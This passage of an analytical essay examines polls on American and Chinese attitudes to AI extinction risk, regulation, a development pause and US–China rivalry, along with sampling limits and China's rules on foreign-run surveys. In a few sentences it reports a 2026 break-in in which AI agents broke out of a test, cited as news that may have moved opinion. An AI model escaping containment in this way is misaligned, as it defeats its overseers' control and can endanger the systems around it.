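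That split makes the break-in an unlikely main cause, since a frightening event should alarm people on both sides. The news may have alarmed conservatives, and President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", may have reassured them. The parties disagree about how serious the danger is as well as about Trump. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But Politico's pollster found that the same share of each party, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

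Other news in September could also have moved opinion. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly quit over the danger of extinction, and 69% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. A poll from that month can't separate the effects of the break-in and the warnings. In the ABC News poll, the most widespread fear was also the one most closely related to the break-in, with 73% seeing a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs. But there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The Argument asked its extinction question in late May and early June, just before the summer, so asking it again would be a better test than any of these comparisons.

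Opinions about the risk of extinction from AI can change. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard built around Soares' book, which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Attendees had chosen to come and answered immediately afterward, so the effect on ordinary citizens would probably be smaller and might not last.

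### A survey of 1,028 Beijing students

The most detailed evidence on Chinese fears of extinction comes from students. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed students at the country's two most prestigious universities, 518 at Peking and 510 at Tsinghua. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, published the results.

The researchers recruited students through Treehole, an online platform that each university restricts to its current students. They paid respondents a random sum of 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through WeChat, the messaging and payment app. Requiring a WeChat ID stopped people from answering twice, though it may also have made some respondents cautious. Anyone on the platform could take part, so this was not a probability sample, even of students at the two universities. About 60% of respondents were men. Neither university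 publishes its gender ratio, but the researchers concluded from indirect sources that the share of men among all students was about the same, and they did not weight the results.

The Chinese survey included several questions from YouGov and Rethink Priorities so that the answers could be compared with American ones. Some terms had no literal Chinese equivalent. For "transformative AI", for example, the survey used the more common phrase "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能).

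One question was how worried students were that "machines with AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race". The published results give agreement instead of worry, with 17% agreeing that AI could pose such a threat, 64% disagreeing and 19% neutral or uncertain. It isn't clear how a student who thought the threat possible but wasn't worried about it would have answered.

The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human intentions, last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American respondents also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so this ranking doesn't show a difference between the countries.

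When the students ranked the dangers of AI itself, existential risk did much better. It got the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance, which got 27%, and came third when the researchers counted all the rankings. The two results are compatible because a student can think nuclear war is far more likely than AI to end humanity and still regard extinction as one of the worst things AI might do.

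Half the students agreed that AI will one day be more intelligent than humans, and 33% disagreed. Only 17% agreed that AI might threaten humanity, so at least a third of all students expected AI to surpass people but did not agree that it might endanger them. This is the main way they differ from people who warn that humans might be unable to correct or stop a much more intelligent system.

American adults seem more likely to expect such systems. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, although more people will rate a claim as moderately likely than will agree with it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also reports that Americans see the development of expert-level and superhuman AI as inevitable.

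Of the students, 80% also agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and just 7% took the opposite view. Even if all of that 7% were among the 17% who saw a threat to humanity, more than half of those who saw a threat did not expect AI to do more harm than good. Some of them may have been neutral about AI overall.

### Is 17% in China comparable with 44% in the United States?

The Jamestown Foundation compares the students' 17% with the 44% of Americans who told YouGov in 2023 that extinction from AI was likely. The two groups differ in several ways, not only in nationality.

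The Americans answered about a year before the students, when the subject was in the news around the time of an open letter in which technology leaders called for a six-month pause in AI development. On YouGov's similar question about concern, the American figure fell ten points between 2023 and late 2024. If belief that extinction was likely fell as much, the American figure closest in time to the student survey would be about 34%, and the gap would be 17 points.

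The answer options probably account for a few more points. The students could choose a neutral answer, and 19% did. Had those students split in the same proportions as the rest, the share who agreed would have been

17.3 / (17.3 + 63.7) ≈ 21%

That would leave a gap of about 13 points, a very rough estimate since the two surveys also used different scales.

The largest remaining difference is between elite students and the general public. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares report that only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. This 30-point gap between two groups in the United States is larger than the one between the Beijing students and American adults. Opinion may have shifted in the year or so between the two polls, which could explain some of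 the gap. But if students at top universities worry less about extinction than other people do, a survey of Peking and Tsinghua students would show low concern whatever the rest of China thought.

The gender balance probably matters much less. Women were seven points less likely than men to agree that AI would do more good than harm, so with equal numbers of each in the sample, agreement would have been only 0.7 points lower.

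On another question, the students were more worried than the Americans. The researchers translated Rethink Priorities' exact wording to ask the students how much they worried about AI's effects on their daily lives. Of the American adults, 72% worried little or not at all, compared with 49% of the students. This result would be hard to explain if Chinese respondents were simply calmer about everything to do with AI.

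I would still guess that the students feared extinction somewhat less than American adults did, since 64% of them rejected the idea outright. But the survey is poor evidence about Chinese adults in general, and the researchers warn against using it that way.

### No national Chinese figure

No pollster appears to have published a national survey of Chinese people about extinction from AI or AI escaping human control (失控). In 2024, the Jamestown Foundation described Chinese survey data on AI risks as limited. Since then, international pollsters such as GlobeScan have asked Chinese people about AI's dangers without naming specific ones.

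*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) comes closer to measuring opinion about loss of control. It analyzes interviews about military AI that Ipsos conducted in January 2026 with 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved killing and in how much the AI decided without a human. In every country, including China, people gave the least support to AI that uses lethal force with full autonomy. So Chinese respondents do care whether a human makes the decision to kill. But a government that deploys an autonomous weapon gives up control on purpose, and people might object to that without imagining an AI that takes control against its makers' wishes.

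Across the nine countries in the same study, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their own side needed it. So even if a survey found high levels of fear of AI in China, that would not by itself show that the public wanted less of it.

The share of the Chinese public that sees AI as a threat to humanity could be low or about as high as the American share. In the United States, the share was 30 points higher among voters than among Harvard undergraduates. If the same gap separates the Chinese public from its elite students, 17% of whom saw a threat, the public's share would be about 47%. If most people outside the universities have never thought about the question, it could be below 17%. There is also no way to tell whether the break-ins of 2026 alarmed people in China, or whether factory workers in Dongguan worry more than programmers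 in Hangzhou. Ipsos already interviews people in both countries every year, so adding Quinnipiac's question to its survey would give a first comparison, if a Chinese fieldwork company could ask it and people answered frankly.

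## Support for regulation, a pause and cooperation with the rival

Several surveys have asked Chinese respondents what governments should do about AI, although nobody has published a national figure for how many Chinese people fear an AI catastrophe. Chinese and American answers both express at least four attitudes. Some people want the government to set requirements for how companies build or use AI, and some want to pause some or all work on advanced AI. Others want their own country to stay ahead of its rival, or want an agreement in which both governments accept common limits or at least work together on safety.

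One person can hold all four. Suppose a retired machinist in Toledo, Ohio, ranks the possible outcomes like this, from best to worst:

1. The United States and China both pause.
2. China pauses and the United States continues.
3. Both continue.
4. The United States pauses and China continues.

An American grandmother might support a worldwide pause in AI development, and an agreement to bring it about, because she likes that outcome best. She might also tell a pollster that American leadership in AI is very important, because without an agreement she would much rather the United States be ahead of China than behind. And she might want rules for the chatbots her grandchildren use, whatever China does.

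An American's support for a pause in AI development can depend on whether she expects China to pause too. Suppose she values a pause by both countries at 3 points, a pause by China alone at 2, no pause at 1 and a pause by the United States alone at 0. If she thinks China will pause with probability p, whatever the United States does, an American pause is worth 3p to her on average, and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. She therefore prefers an American pause only if p is above one half. If a pollster asks her about "a pause" without mentioning China, the pollster can't distinguish her "yes" from that of someone who would want the United States to pause alone.

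### Rules are popular in both countries

Of the Peking and Tsinghua students surveyed in 2024, 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI and 6% disagreed, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Of the same students, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, so at least 65% were optimistic about AI and still supported regulating it.

An earlier Chinese survey found even more support. Soon after the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research organization, put an anonymous questionnaire online and collected 566 answers by April 4. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports that 91% wanted ethics, safety and governance frameworks to be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services, and even among people who worked on large models, 81% agreed. But the respondents were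 far from typical. Many were AI researchers or other specialists, and 92% had already known about "giant AI models", only a few months after ChatGPT came out. The question was also about how organizations use models, not whether companies may train more powerful ones.

American support for regulating AI depends on how specific the proposal is. In a Harris-MITRE poll in November 2022, 82% of adults supported government regulation of AI. When Rethink Priorities later asked about federal regulation, 70% were in favor. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favor and 41% opposed. The samples and dates differ, but some of the 27-point gap between the Harris-MITRE and Monmouth polls probably comes from people who like the idea of regulation better than a new agency.

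The best recent source that puts the same question to both publics is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States, and asked how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation". Agreement was strongest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, even though the Chinese and American publics are 47 points apart on whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

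The two publics differ more when safety competes with something else. Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two made-up proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Across all seven countries, safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 points.

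The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If they were in fact indifferent, a difference at least this large would still turn up about seven times in 100. The Chinese public wants AI regulated about as much as Americans do, but it is less clear that it wants regulation to put safety before innovation. For a leader considering restraint, this matters more than overall support for regulation, because restraint means giving up some innovation.

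### What trust does to the answer

The statement "the government should regulate AI" means something different to people who trust their government than to people who don't. The communications firm Edelman finds that 86% of people in China trust their government, compared with 39% in the United States. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%.

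This distrust predates ChatGPT. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for a report by GovAI (2019), an AI governance research center. Only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with 41% for technology companies.

A Beijing student who says the government should regulate AI may only mean that AI is the government's responsibility and that officials will handle it. China already regulates AI, so she may simply approve of the current situation. An American who gives the same answer is more likely to be dissatisfied and to want the companies restrained. She may still oppose a particular bill because she distrusts the agency that would enforce it.

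Trust in government seems to raise Americans' support for strict measures on AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative survey from 2023 and found that people who trust the government more are more likely to support slowing AI development and banning advanced systems. People who trust AI companies are less likely to support these measures. The paper points to a similar pattern in environmental policy, where people who trust the government are more willing to accept taxes and regulations that burden them.

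Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found no link between trust in government and support for regulation. The two studies may differ because trust affects only people's views on a ban. A ban could take away a product they use, while they give up nothing by saying AI "requires regulation." Both studies found that people who see more risk in AI want more regulation. Americans are more worried than Chinese people, which would explain how they can support rules just as much with less than half the trust in government.

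The Chinese figures also lack a baseline. If 85% of students would say that the government should regulate video games, food delivery or almost anything else, their answer about AI is weak evidence of concern about AI in particular. Respondents may also be reluctant to tell a stranger that the Chinese government should stay out of something.

### A pause divides Chinese respondents and attracts Americans

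In the Chinese surveys, support for a pause is much lower than support for rules. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence found that 27% supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models, 31% opposed a pause, and 30% did not believe one would be effective. A year later, 35% of the Peking and Tsinghua students agreed that the world should pause the development of large-scale AI systems for at least six months, and 43% disagreed.

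American polls found majority support for a pause on AI. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favor, depending on the wording, and 19% to 23% opposed. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% would support a pause and 25% would oppose it.

These polls offered different ways of not taking a side, so the last column of the table leaves out everyone who didn't.

| Sample | For a pause | Against | For, among those who took a side |
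|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 566 people in China, 2023 | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Peking and Tsinghua students, 2024 | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Rethink Priorities, US adults, 2023 | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| YouGov, US adults, 2023 | 58–61% | 19–23% | 72–76% |

The difference between the countries is between 15 and 31 points, large but smaller than the gap on AI's benefits. Part of this difference must come from who answered. Both Chinese samples consist mostly of educated people with an interest in technology, and Lundgren and Tallberg find that people with high education, high income and professional jobs favor safety over innovation less strongly than others. A survey of ordinary Chinese adults might find more support for a pause than there was in either sample.

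The American figures may also be a little high. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. Rethink Priorities said "some" technology leaders and found support seven to ten points lower. Other differences between the polls could explain the gap, but the number of signatories could reasonably sway a respondent who had never thought about the subject.

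Almost a third of the Chinese respondents in 2023 rejected the pause on practical grounds, an answer that the American questions apparently didn't offer. Some wrote that really stopping was impossible, or that six months would change nothing and the call for a pause was "just a show". These respondents may fear AI as much as the pause's supporters do. Others thought that governments should keep developing AI while governing it. Of the 31% who opposed the pause, 83% still wanted mandatory safety frameworks, or about a quarter of the whole sample. It would be a mistake to count them as opponents of AI safety, or to treat the 91% who want mandatory frameworks as supporters of restraint.

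The supporters' reasons were closer to those of American campaigners. They worried about lack of control, threats to human existence and regulators having no effective way to keep up. So some educated Chinese did have these concerns in 2023, although the survey doesn't show how many held each one.

All these polls were conducted before AI agents broke out of a test in 2026 and before AI companies themselves called for a slower pace. In a more recent AP-NORC poll, from 2026, most Americans said AI was developing too fast. That is consistent with majority support for a pause but doesn't establish it, because people can think AI is developing too fast without wanting development to stop. Polling by the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 letter, suggests that Americans consider superhuman AI inevitable. If they do, some may now share the Chinese respondents' doubt that a pause would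 work.

### Staying ahead of China matters to some Americans more than others

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. President Trump has said that the United States must have the most powerful AI in the world. Among Republicans, 54% rated leadership as extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats.

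Age makes an even bigger difference. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% gave one of the top two answers, compared with 26% of those under 30. This may be because older people remember the Cold War, or because younger people see AI mainly as a threat to their chances of getting a first job. Pew's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether today's young adults will care more about leadership as they get older.

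Many Americans who worry about AI still want the United States to lead in it. In the same Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 77% thought that leading was at least somewhat important. These shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of Americans held both views, and they may want their country to win the race even if they would prefer that there were no race.

Many Americans also think their country is behind. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% named the United States, and a third were not sure. Believing that China is ahead could reduce support for restraint, since people who think they are losing may expect a pause to make things worse. It could also slightly increase support for an agreement, because someone who thinks China is ahead should welcome one that stops both countries where they are, or at least stops the leader.

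### Cooperation is popular until it has to be specified

When asked whether AI could be developed safely without cooperation between the United States and China, 61% of the Beijing students said no, 26% thought it would develop safely regardless, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Because 85% of the students wanted their own government to regulate AI, at least 46% both wanted regulation and thought safe development required cooperation.

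The question measured a belief about safety, not support for a treaty. A student could think that cooperation is necessary but that Washington will never agree to it, or that it would require giving up too much. The question also didn't define cooperation. For a Chinese student in 2024, it might well have meant the United States ending its restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, which is close to the opposite of what many Americans would want from a deal.

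Polls by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that advocates government action against the dangers of advanced AI, found support for both cooperating with China and restricting its access to technology. In one poll, 59% supported an agreement between the two countries to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20% did not. In another, 71% disapproved of the American company Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China, and 18% approved. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 30% would have wanted both a drone agreement and no chip sales. The institute's aims influence which questions it asks, though they don't make its numbers wrong. Neither question mentioned what the United States might have to give up.

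In GovAI's 2018 survey, 49% of the respondents who read no arguments for or against an arms race agreed that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages", while 16% disagreed. On average, respondents put the chance of cooperation at 48% for making AI systems safe and aligned with human values, and at 40% for preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy.

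A more recent experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg suggests that neither public is eager for international rules. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and the Chinese preferred national regulation, while people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. The researchers suggest that people in the two leading AI powers have less to gain from sharing authority. The Chinese preference can be reconciled with the views of the 61% of Beijing students, since someone might want China to write its own rules for hospitals and employers and still think that the most dangerous systems require an understanding with Washington. In the pooled results, respondents preferred international rules more clearly for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing, which hints at this distinction.

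### What happens when people hear about a rival

An obvious argument against restraint in either country is that the other won't stop. A poll that doesn't mention the other country measures opinion before respondents have heard this argument. Two American experiments give some idea of how the argument affects opinion.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, a majority of Americans opposed them, as she recalls in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Most military personnel in the survey were also opposed, and people who were unsure leaned toward caution. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, then tested how firm that opposition was.

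Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked one group a question about autonomous weapons similar to Carpenter's, with no added context. He randomly assigned others to read more about the weapons first. Some read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, some that they were not, and some that they would protect American troops. The group without context mostly opposed the weapons, as Carpenter's respondents had, but support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which covers a lecture by Horowitz, reports that moral objections also weakened when people heard that adversaries were already developing the weapons.

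Carpenter objected that Horowitz had asked people to think only about short-term military necessity. The versions of his survey question left out civilian deaths and how such weapons might dehumanize war over the long run, so she thought they measured what people find expedient, not what they find right. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He argued that most people know little about the subject and form their opinions as politicians and campaigners present it to them. He conceded that he had not tested a version in which the weapons were worse than other weapons, which he expected would increase opposition.

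Carpenter's figure is the better guide to what people think when nobody is trying to persuade them. Horowitz's result is more useful for judging what would happen if a president proposed a limit on AI and faced months of advertisements and speeches about China. That result came from a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. It was also about weapons, where it is obvious what falling behind an enemy means. Support for a limit on training chatbots might hold up better, unless people come to think of all advanced AI as a weapon.

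Zhang and Dafoe's experiment was about AI more broadly, though still with a military emphasis. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, all 2,000 respondents read that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in an "AI arms race". About a quarter read nothing more. The others read one of three additional texts:

- The nationalist text argued that the United States must invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
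- The war-risk text warned that racing countries might deploy systems they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on a third world war.
- The common-humanity text gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who added that good management could make AI benefit everyone.

Everyone then rated two statements in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the race. The other was the statement about giving up some advantages to cooperate.

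| Text | Agreed to invest more | Agreed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional text | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

Responses differed little between the groups. With about 500 people in each group, a difference between two groups has a margin of error of around six points, and none of the changes in the table is that large. The report says that the war-risk text reduced agreement with investing by 27%, but that figure appears to be a proportional fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share who agreed fell by only three points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. The nationalist text, which a politician opposed to restraint would be most likely to use, had no clear effect on responses to either statement.

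All four groups read about the arms race with China, including the one that got no further text, so the experiment cannot show whether mentioning China changes opinion. It tests whether arguments change the minds of people who have just read about the rival. To measure the effect of mentioning China, researchers would have to ask some people about limits on AI without mentioning it.

The answers show that racing and cooperating seemed compatible to many Americans. The correlation between the two was −0.05, which means the ratings were almost unrelated. A correlation of −1 would mean that people who favored one policy always opposed the other. GovAI adds that 29% of those who wanted to cooperate also wanted to invest more. If the answers were unrelated, the share should be almost half, so the 29% may leave out some people who agreed with both. But even 29% includes many people who want a deal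 and want to be strong if there isn't one. The war-risk text made people more likely to see the two policies as alternatives.

Newer studies have mostly varied other things. *Algorithmic Aversion*, for instance, tests whether opinion on autonomous weapons responds to worries about accidents, unclear responsibility and the indignity of being killed by a machine. The nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues is more relevant to rivalry, although it measures associations and did not assign people different texts. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were more supportive of military AI, but seeing AI as beneficial predicted support even more strongly. If that holds within China, people who value AI in areas such as health care may also be the most willing to support its use by the army.

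## Who gets asked in China, and what may be asked

Ipsos warns that its respondents in mainland China are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, but it treats its American sample as representative. So the 85% of Chinese respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI come mostly from the better-off part of the population.

### What the missing people probably think

Surveys in other countries suggest that the people missing from the Chinese sample are less positive about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a report on Pew surveys in 25 countries, found that people with less education generally lean more toward concern, while people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited. China was not among the 25 countries, but if the Chinese are similar, a sample with more farmers would show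 less enthusiasm.

Pew's surveys in some other countries give an idea of how much less. In India, Indonesia and Nigeria, Pew interviewed nationally representative samples face to face, reaching people online surveys miss.

| Country | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
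| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |

Indonesians are about as excited as the Chinese in the Ipsos data, yet in Pew's survey only 14% were mainly excited, four points more than in the United States. Much of that drop must come from Pew's middle answer, but the sample probably matters too. About four in ten Indonesians told Pew they had heard nothing about AI, and few such people are likely to take an online survey.

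Online samples don't fully explain the low worry about AI in Indonesia and India, although they may explain some of the enthusiasm. The share of people who were mainly concerned was 18 points lower in Indonesia than in the United States, and 31 points lower in India. Part of the Indian gap reflects unfamiliarity, since about a quarter of Indians gave no answer. But among those who did answer, 26% of Indians were mainly concerned, compared with 51% of Americans.

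The University of Melbourne and KPMG also used online samples. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) describes inviting members of "representative research panels" in each country. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* lists China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as the emerging economies with the most consistently positive views. Pew's table includes two of those six countries, and the share of people who are mainly excited is no more than 20% in either.

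Telephone surveys can reach rural China. *What Chinese Citizens Really Think About Their Country’s Global Role* (2025) describes one that NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, ran for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center. The interviewers called from outside China, spoke Mandarin and had training in regional dialects. NORC says the sample represented both rural and urban people, but acknowledges that people interested in public affairs may have been more willing to take part. Respondents expressed what NORC calls "sober economic optimism" and confidence in China's technological innovation. This suggests that optimism about the country extends beyond the big cities, but the survey was about China's place in the world, so it doesn't show what rural people think of AI.

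### How low could the Chinese figure go?

Simple arithmetic limits how much of the gap poor coverage can explain. Let s be the share of Chinese adults who belong to the kind of group that Ipsos reaches, and r the share of everyone else who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. The national figure is then

85% × s + r × (1 − s)

Since r can't be negative, the national figure is at least 85% × s. It could be as low as the American 38% only if s were below about 45%, and s would have to be lower still if anyone outside the group were positive.

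The table shows the national figure for several assumed values. None of them is a measurement.

| Share of adults in the group Ipsos reaches (s) | Nobody else positive | 40% of the rest positive | 60% of the rest positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 76% | 80% |
| 60% | 51% | 67% | 75% |
| 45% | 38% | 60% | 71% |

If the group makes up 60% of adults, and the rest are about as positive as Americans, the national figure is 67%, still 29 points above the United States. That is close to the untraced 69% from Xinhua, which may be a coincidence.

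The bound assumes that the 85% figure holds for all urban, educated or affluent people, including those who would never join a survey panel. If panel members like technology more than their neighbors do, the true figure for the group might be 70%. With s at 60% and 40% of the rest positive, the national figure would then fall to 58%. Correcting for coverage could plausibly remove more than half of the gap, but would remove all of it only in a very unusual country.

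The gap in worry is smaller, so it is more sensitive to who is left out of the sample. At the extreme, if the group Ipsos samples is 60% of adults and everyone outside it is nervous, the share of Chinese people whom AI products make nervous rises from Ipsos' 40% to 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 64%, the same as the American share. That extreme is hard to believe, and Pew's results from India and Indonesia are evidence against it. If people outside the group are as nervous as Americans, the Chinese figure is about 50%, and the gap shrinks from 24 points to 14. A leader who used the Ipsos table to judge how many Chinese people would welcome limits on AI could easily underestimate the number by a tenth of the population.

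### Permission to ask

A foreign organization may survey people in China only through an institution that holds a license for foreign-related surveys. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004) apply this rule to any survey in China that a foreign organization or person commissions, pays for or helps to run, and to any survey whose results a Chinese institution plans to give to someone abroad.

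The rules treat two types of survey differently, which matters for questions about AI. A "market investigation" collects information about the performance and prospects of goods and commercial services, and requires only the license. A "social investigation" collects other information about society, by questionnaire, interview or any other means, and each one also needs the government's approval.

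A German university that wants to ask adults across China whether AI might escape human control must hire a licensed Chinese institution. The institution sends the contract, the research plan and the full questionnaire to the National Bureau of Statistics, which has 20 working days to decide and can take ten more. If the university then wants to change a question, the institution must apply again. The front page of the approved questionnaire must show the license number, the approving office and the approval number, and the interviewer must tell respondents about them. Respondents therefore know that the government has seen the questions, which may affect how frankly they answer.

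Ipsos' question about whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks could pass as market research, but a question about human extinction almost certainly couldn't. This is an interpretation of the definitions, and officials may draw the line elsewhere. If it is right, pollsters have a reason to prefer questions about products, which are the ones Chinese respondents seem to answer most positively.

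The measures prohibit surveys that may, among other things, harm national security, leak state secrets, violate religious policy or damage social stability. A final clause covers any other circumstances that laws or state rules provide for. The list describes consequences rather than topics, and it doesn't mention AI. But a survey company can't be sure whether an official will think that asking about mass unemployment, for instance, undermines social stability. If one doubtful question could delay an entire project, the company has good reason to leave that question out.

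The fines are small. The fine for conducting a nonprofit survey without approval is 500 to 1,000 yuan, about $70 to $140, and the maximum for a commercial firm is 30,000 yuan, although serious cases can lead to prosecution. An applicant for a license must also have no record of a major illegal act in the previous two years. Losing the license would do much more harm than the fine to a company that depends on foreign clients.

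These controls are older than the current rivalry over AI. According to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004), the measures replaced interim rules from 1999, and officials said they were meant to protect national security, state secrets and social stability. The State Council of China's *Implementing Regulations for the Statistics Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) gave the system a newer legal basis. A more recent set of approval rules, the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *行政许可事项实施规范*, prohibits the same consequences and still requires the questionnaire in advance. It no longer requires a copy of the license, and it provides for spot checks and follow-up on reports of unapproved surveys.

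Officially, approval is free, has no quota and takes about a month. But NORC calls the process "prohibitively complex", which is why it telephoned respondents from abroad. The 2004 measures don't mention calls from outside the country.

### Why Pew's 2025 survey has no Chinese figure

Pew used to poll in China, and its spring 2016 survey there used face-to-face interviews (Wike and Stokes, *Methodology*, 2016). By 2023, *Measuring Religion in China* (Pew Research Center, 2023) reported that Pew, "like other non-Chinese organizations, is not allowed to conduct surveys in China." That restriction would be enough to explain China's absence from the 2025 survey on AI.

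Pew's statement seems to conflict with the Chinese figures from Ipsos, Gallup and others. The 2004 measures could explain both, because they bar foreign organizations from surveying directly but allow them to commission a licensed institution. They don't explain why Pew could poll in 2016 and not in 2023, since they were in force in both years. Either officials became stricter in practice or Pew's circumstances changed.

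China's absence from the 2025 survey is a loss, because the survey included people with little education and no interest in technology, and it asked whether people trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89% did, compared with 44% in the United States. A Chinese figure would have helped show whether low worry about AI comes from confidence in the government.

### The questions that Ipsos reports without China

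A survey that includes China may not ask every question there. The 2026 Ipsos report gives averages for 31 countries but no figure for China on its items about using AI for national security and AI-generated political advertising. Ipsos does not give a reason.

A general ban on military subjects probably doesn't explain the omission. In January 2026, Ipsos asked people in China about military AI, including weapons that kill without a human decision (Jungherr et al.). Other researchers have asked Chinese respondents whether AI needs regulation. So pollsters can sometimes ask about sensitive uses of AI in China, and a question's absence from one survey doesn't prove that officials rejected it.

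The national security item would have been especially useful for judging support for restraint. Someone who likes AI because it shortens hospital queues might accept a limit on the largest models if the hospital's software kept working. Someone who likes it because it makes China stronger would probably object, at least if the United States did not accept the same limit. Ipsos' broad question about benefits puts both in the same category, and the missing item might have helped separate them.

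Leaving out questions can also make a country look more optimistic. Americans are far more optimistic about AI's effect on medical care than on elections. If a pollster asked Americans about both but Chinese respondents only about medicine, the Chinese would seem more optimistic on average even if the two publics agreed completely. People everywhere may be pessimistic about political advertising, so leaving it out could make the Chinese results somewhat too optimistic as a set, though it wouldn't affect the answers to any single question.

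A reader could easily overlook the omission. On benefits and drawbacks, the average for all 32 countries is 55%. Without China it would be

(32 × 55 − 85) / 31 ≈ 54%

A 31-country average therefore looks much like a 32-country one, and it contains no information about China.

### Whether the same question means the same thing

Translation can change survey results substantially, as Pew's attempts to count religious people in China show. China Christian Daily's *Pew Revises Method for Measuring Religion in China* (2025) explains that Pew first classified 52% of the Chinese population as having no religion. The figure rose to 87% when Pew switched to a single question, "What is your religion?", which uses the Chinese word *zongjiao*. That word refers to organized religion, and many people who burn offerings for their ancestors don't think of the practice as *zongjiao*. The change of measure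 moved the result by 35 points, three quarters of the gap between Chinese and American views of AI's benefits.

AI probably translates better than religion, because both publics use many of the same kinds of products and "artificial intelligence" has a standard Chinese equivalent. But people may still picture different things when they hear the term. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. When interviewers asked what AI was, people usually talked about chatbots and left out search tools and smart home devices. An abstract definition of AI as computers doing things that usually require human thinking confused more people than it helped.

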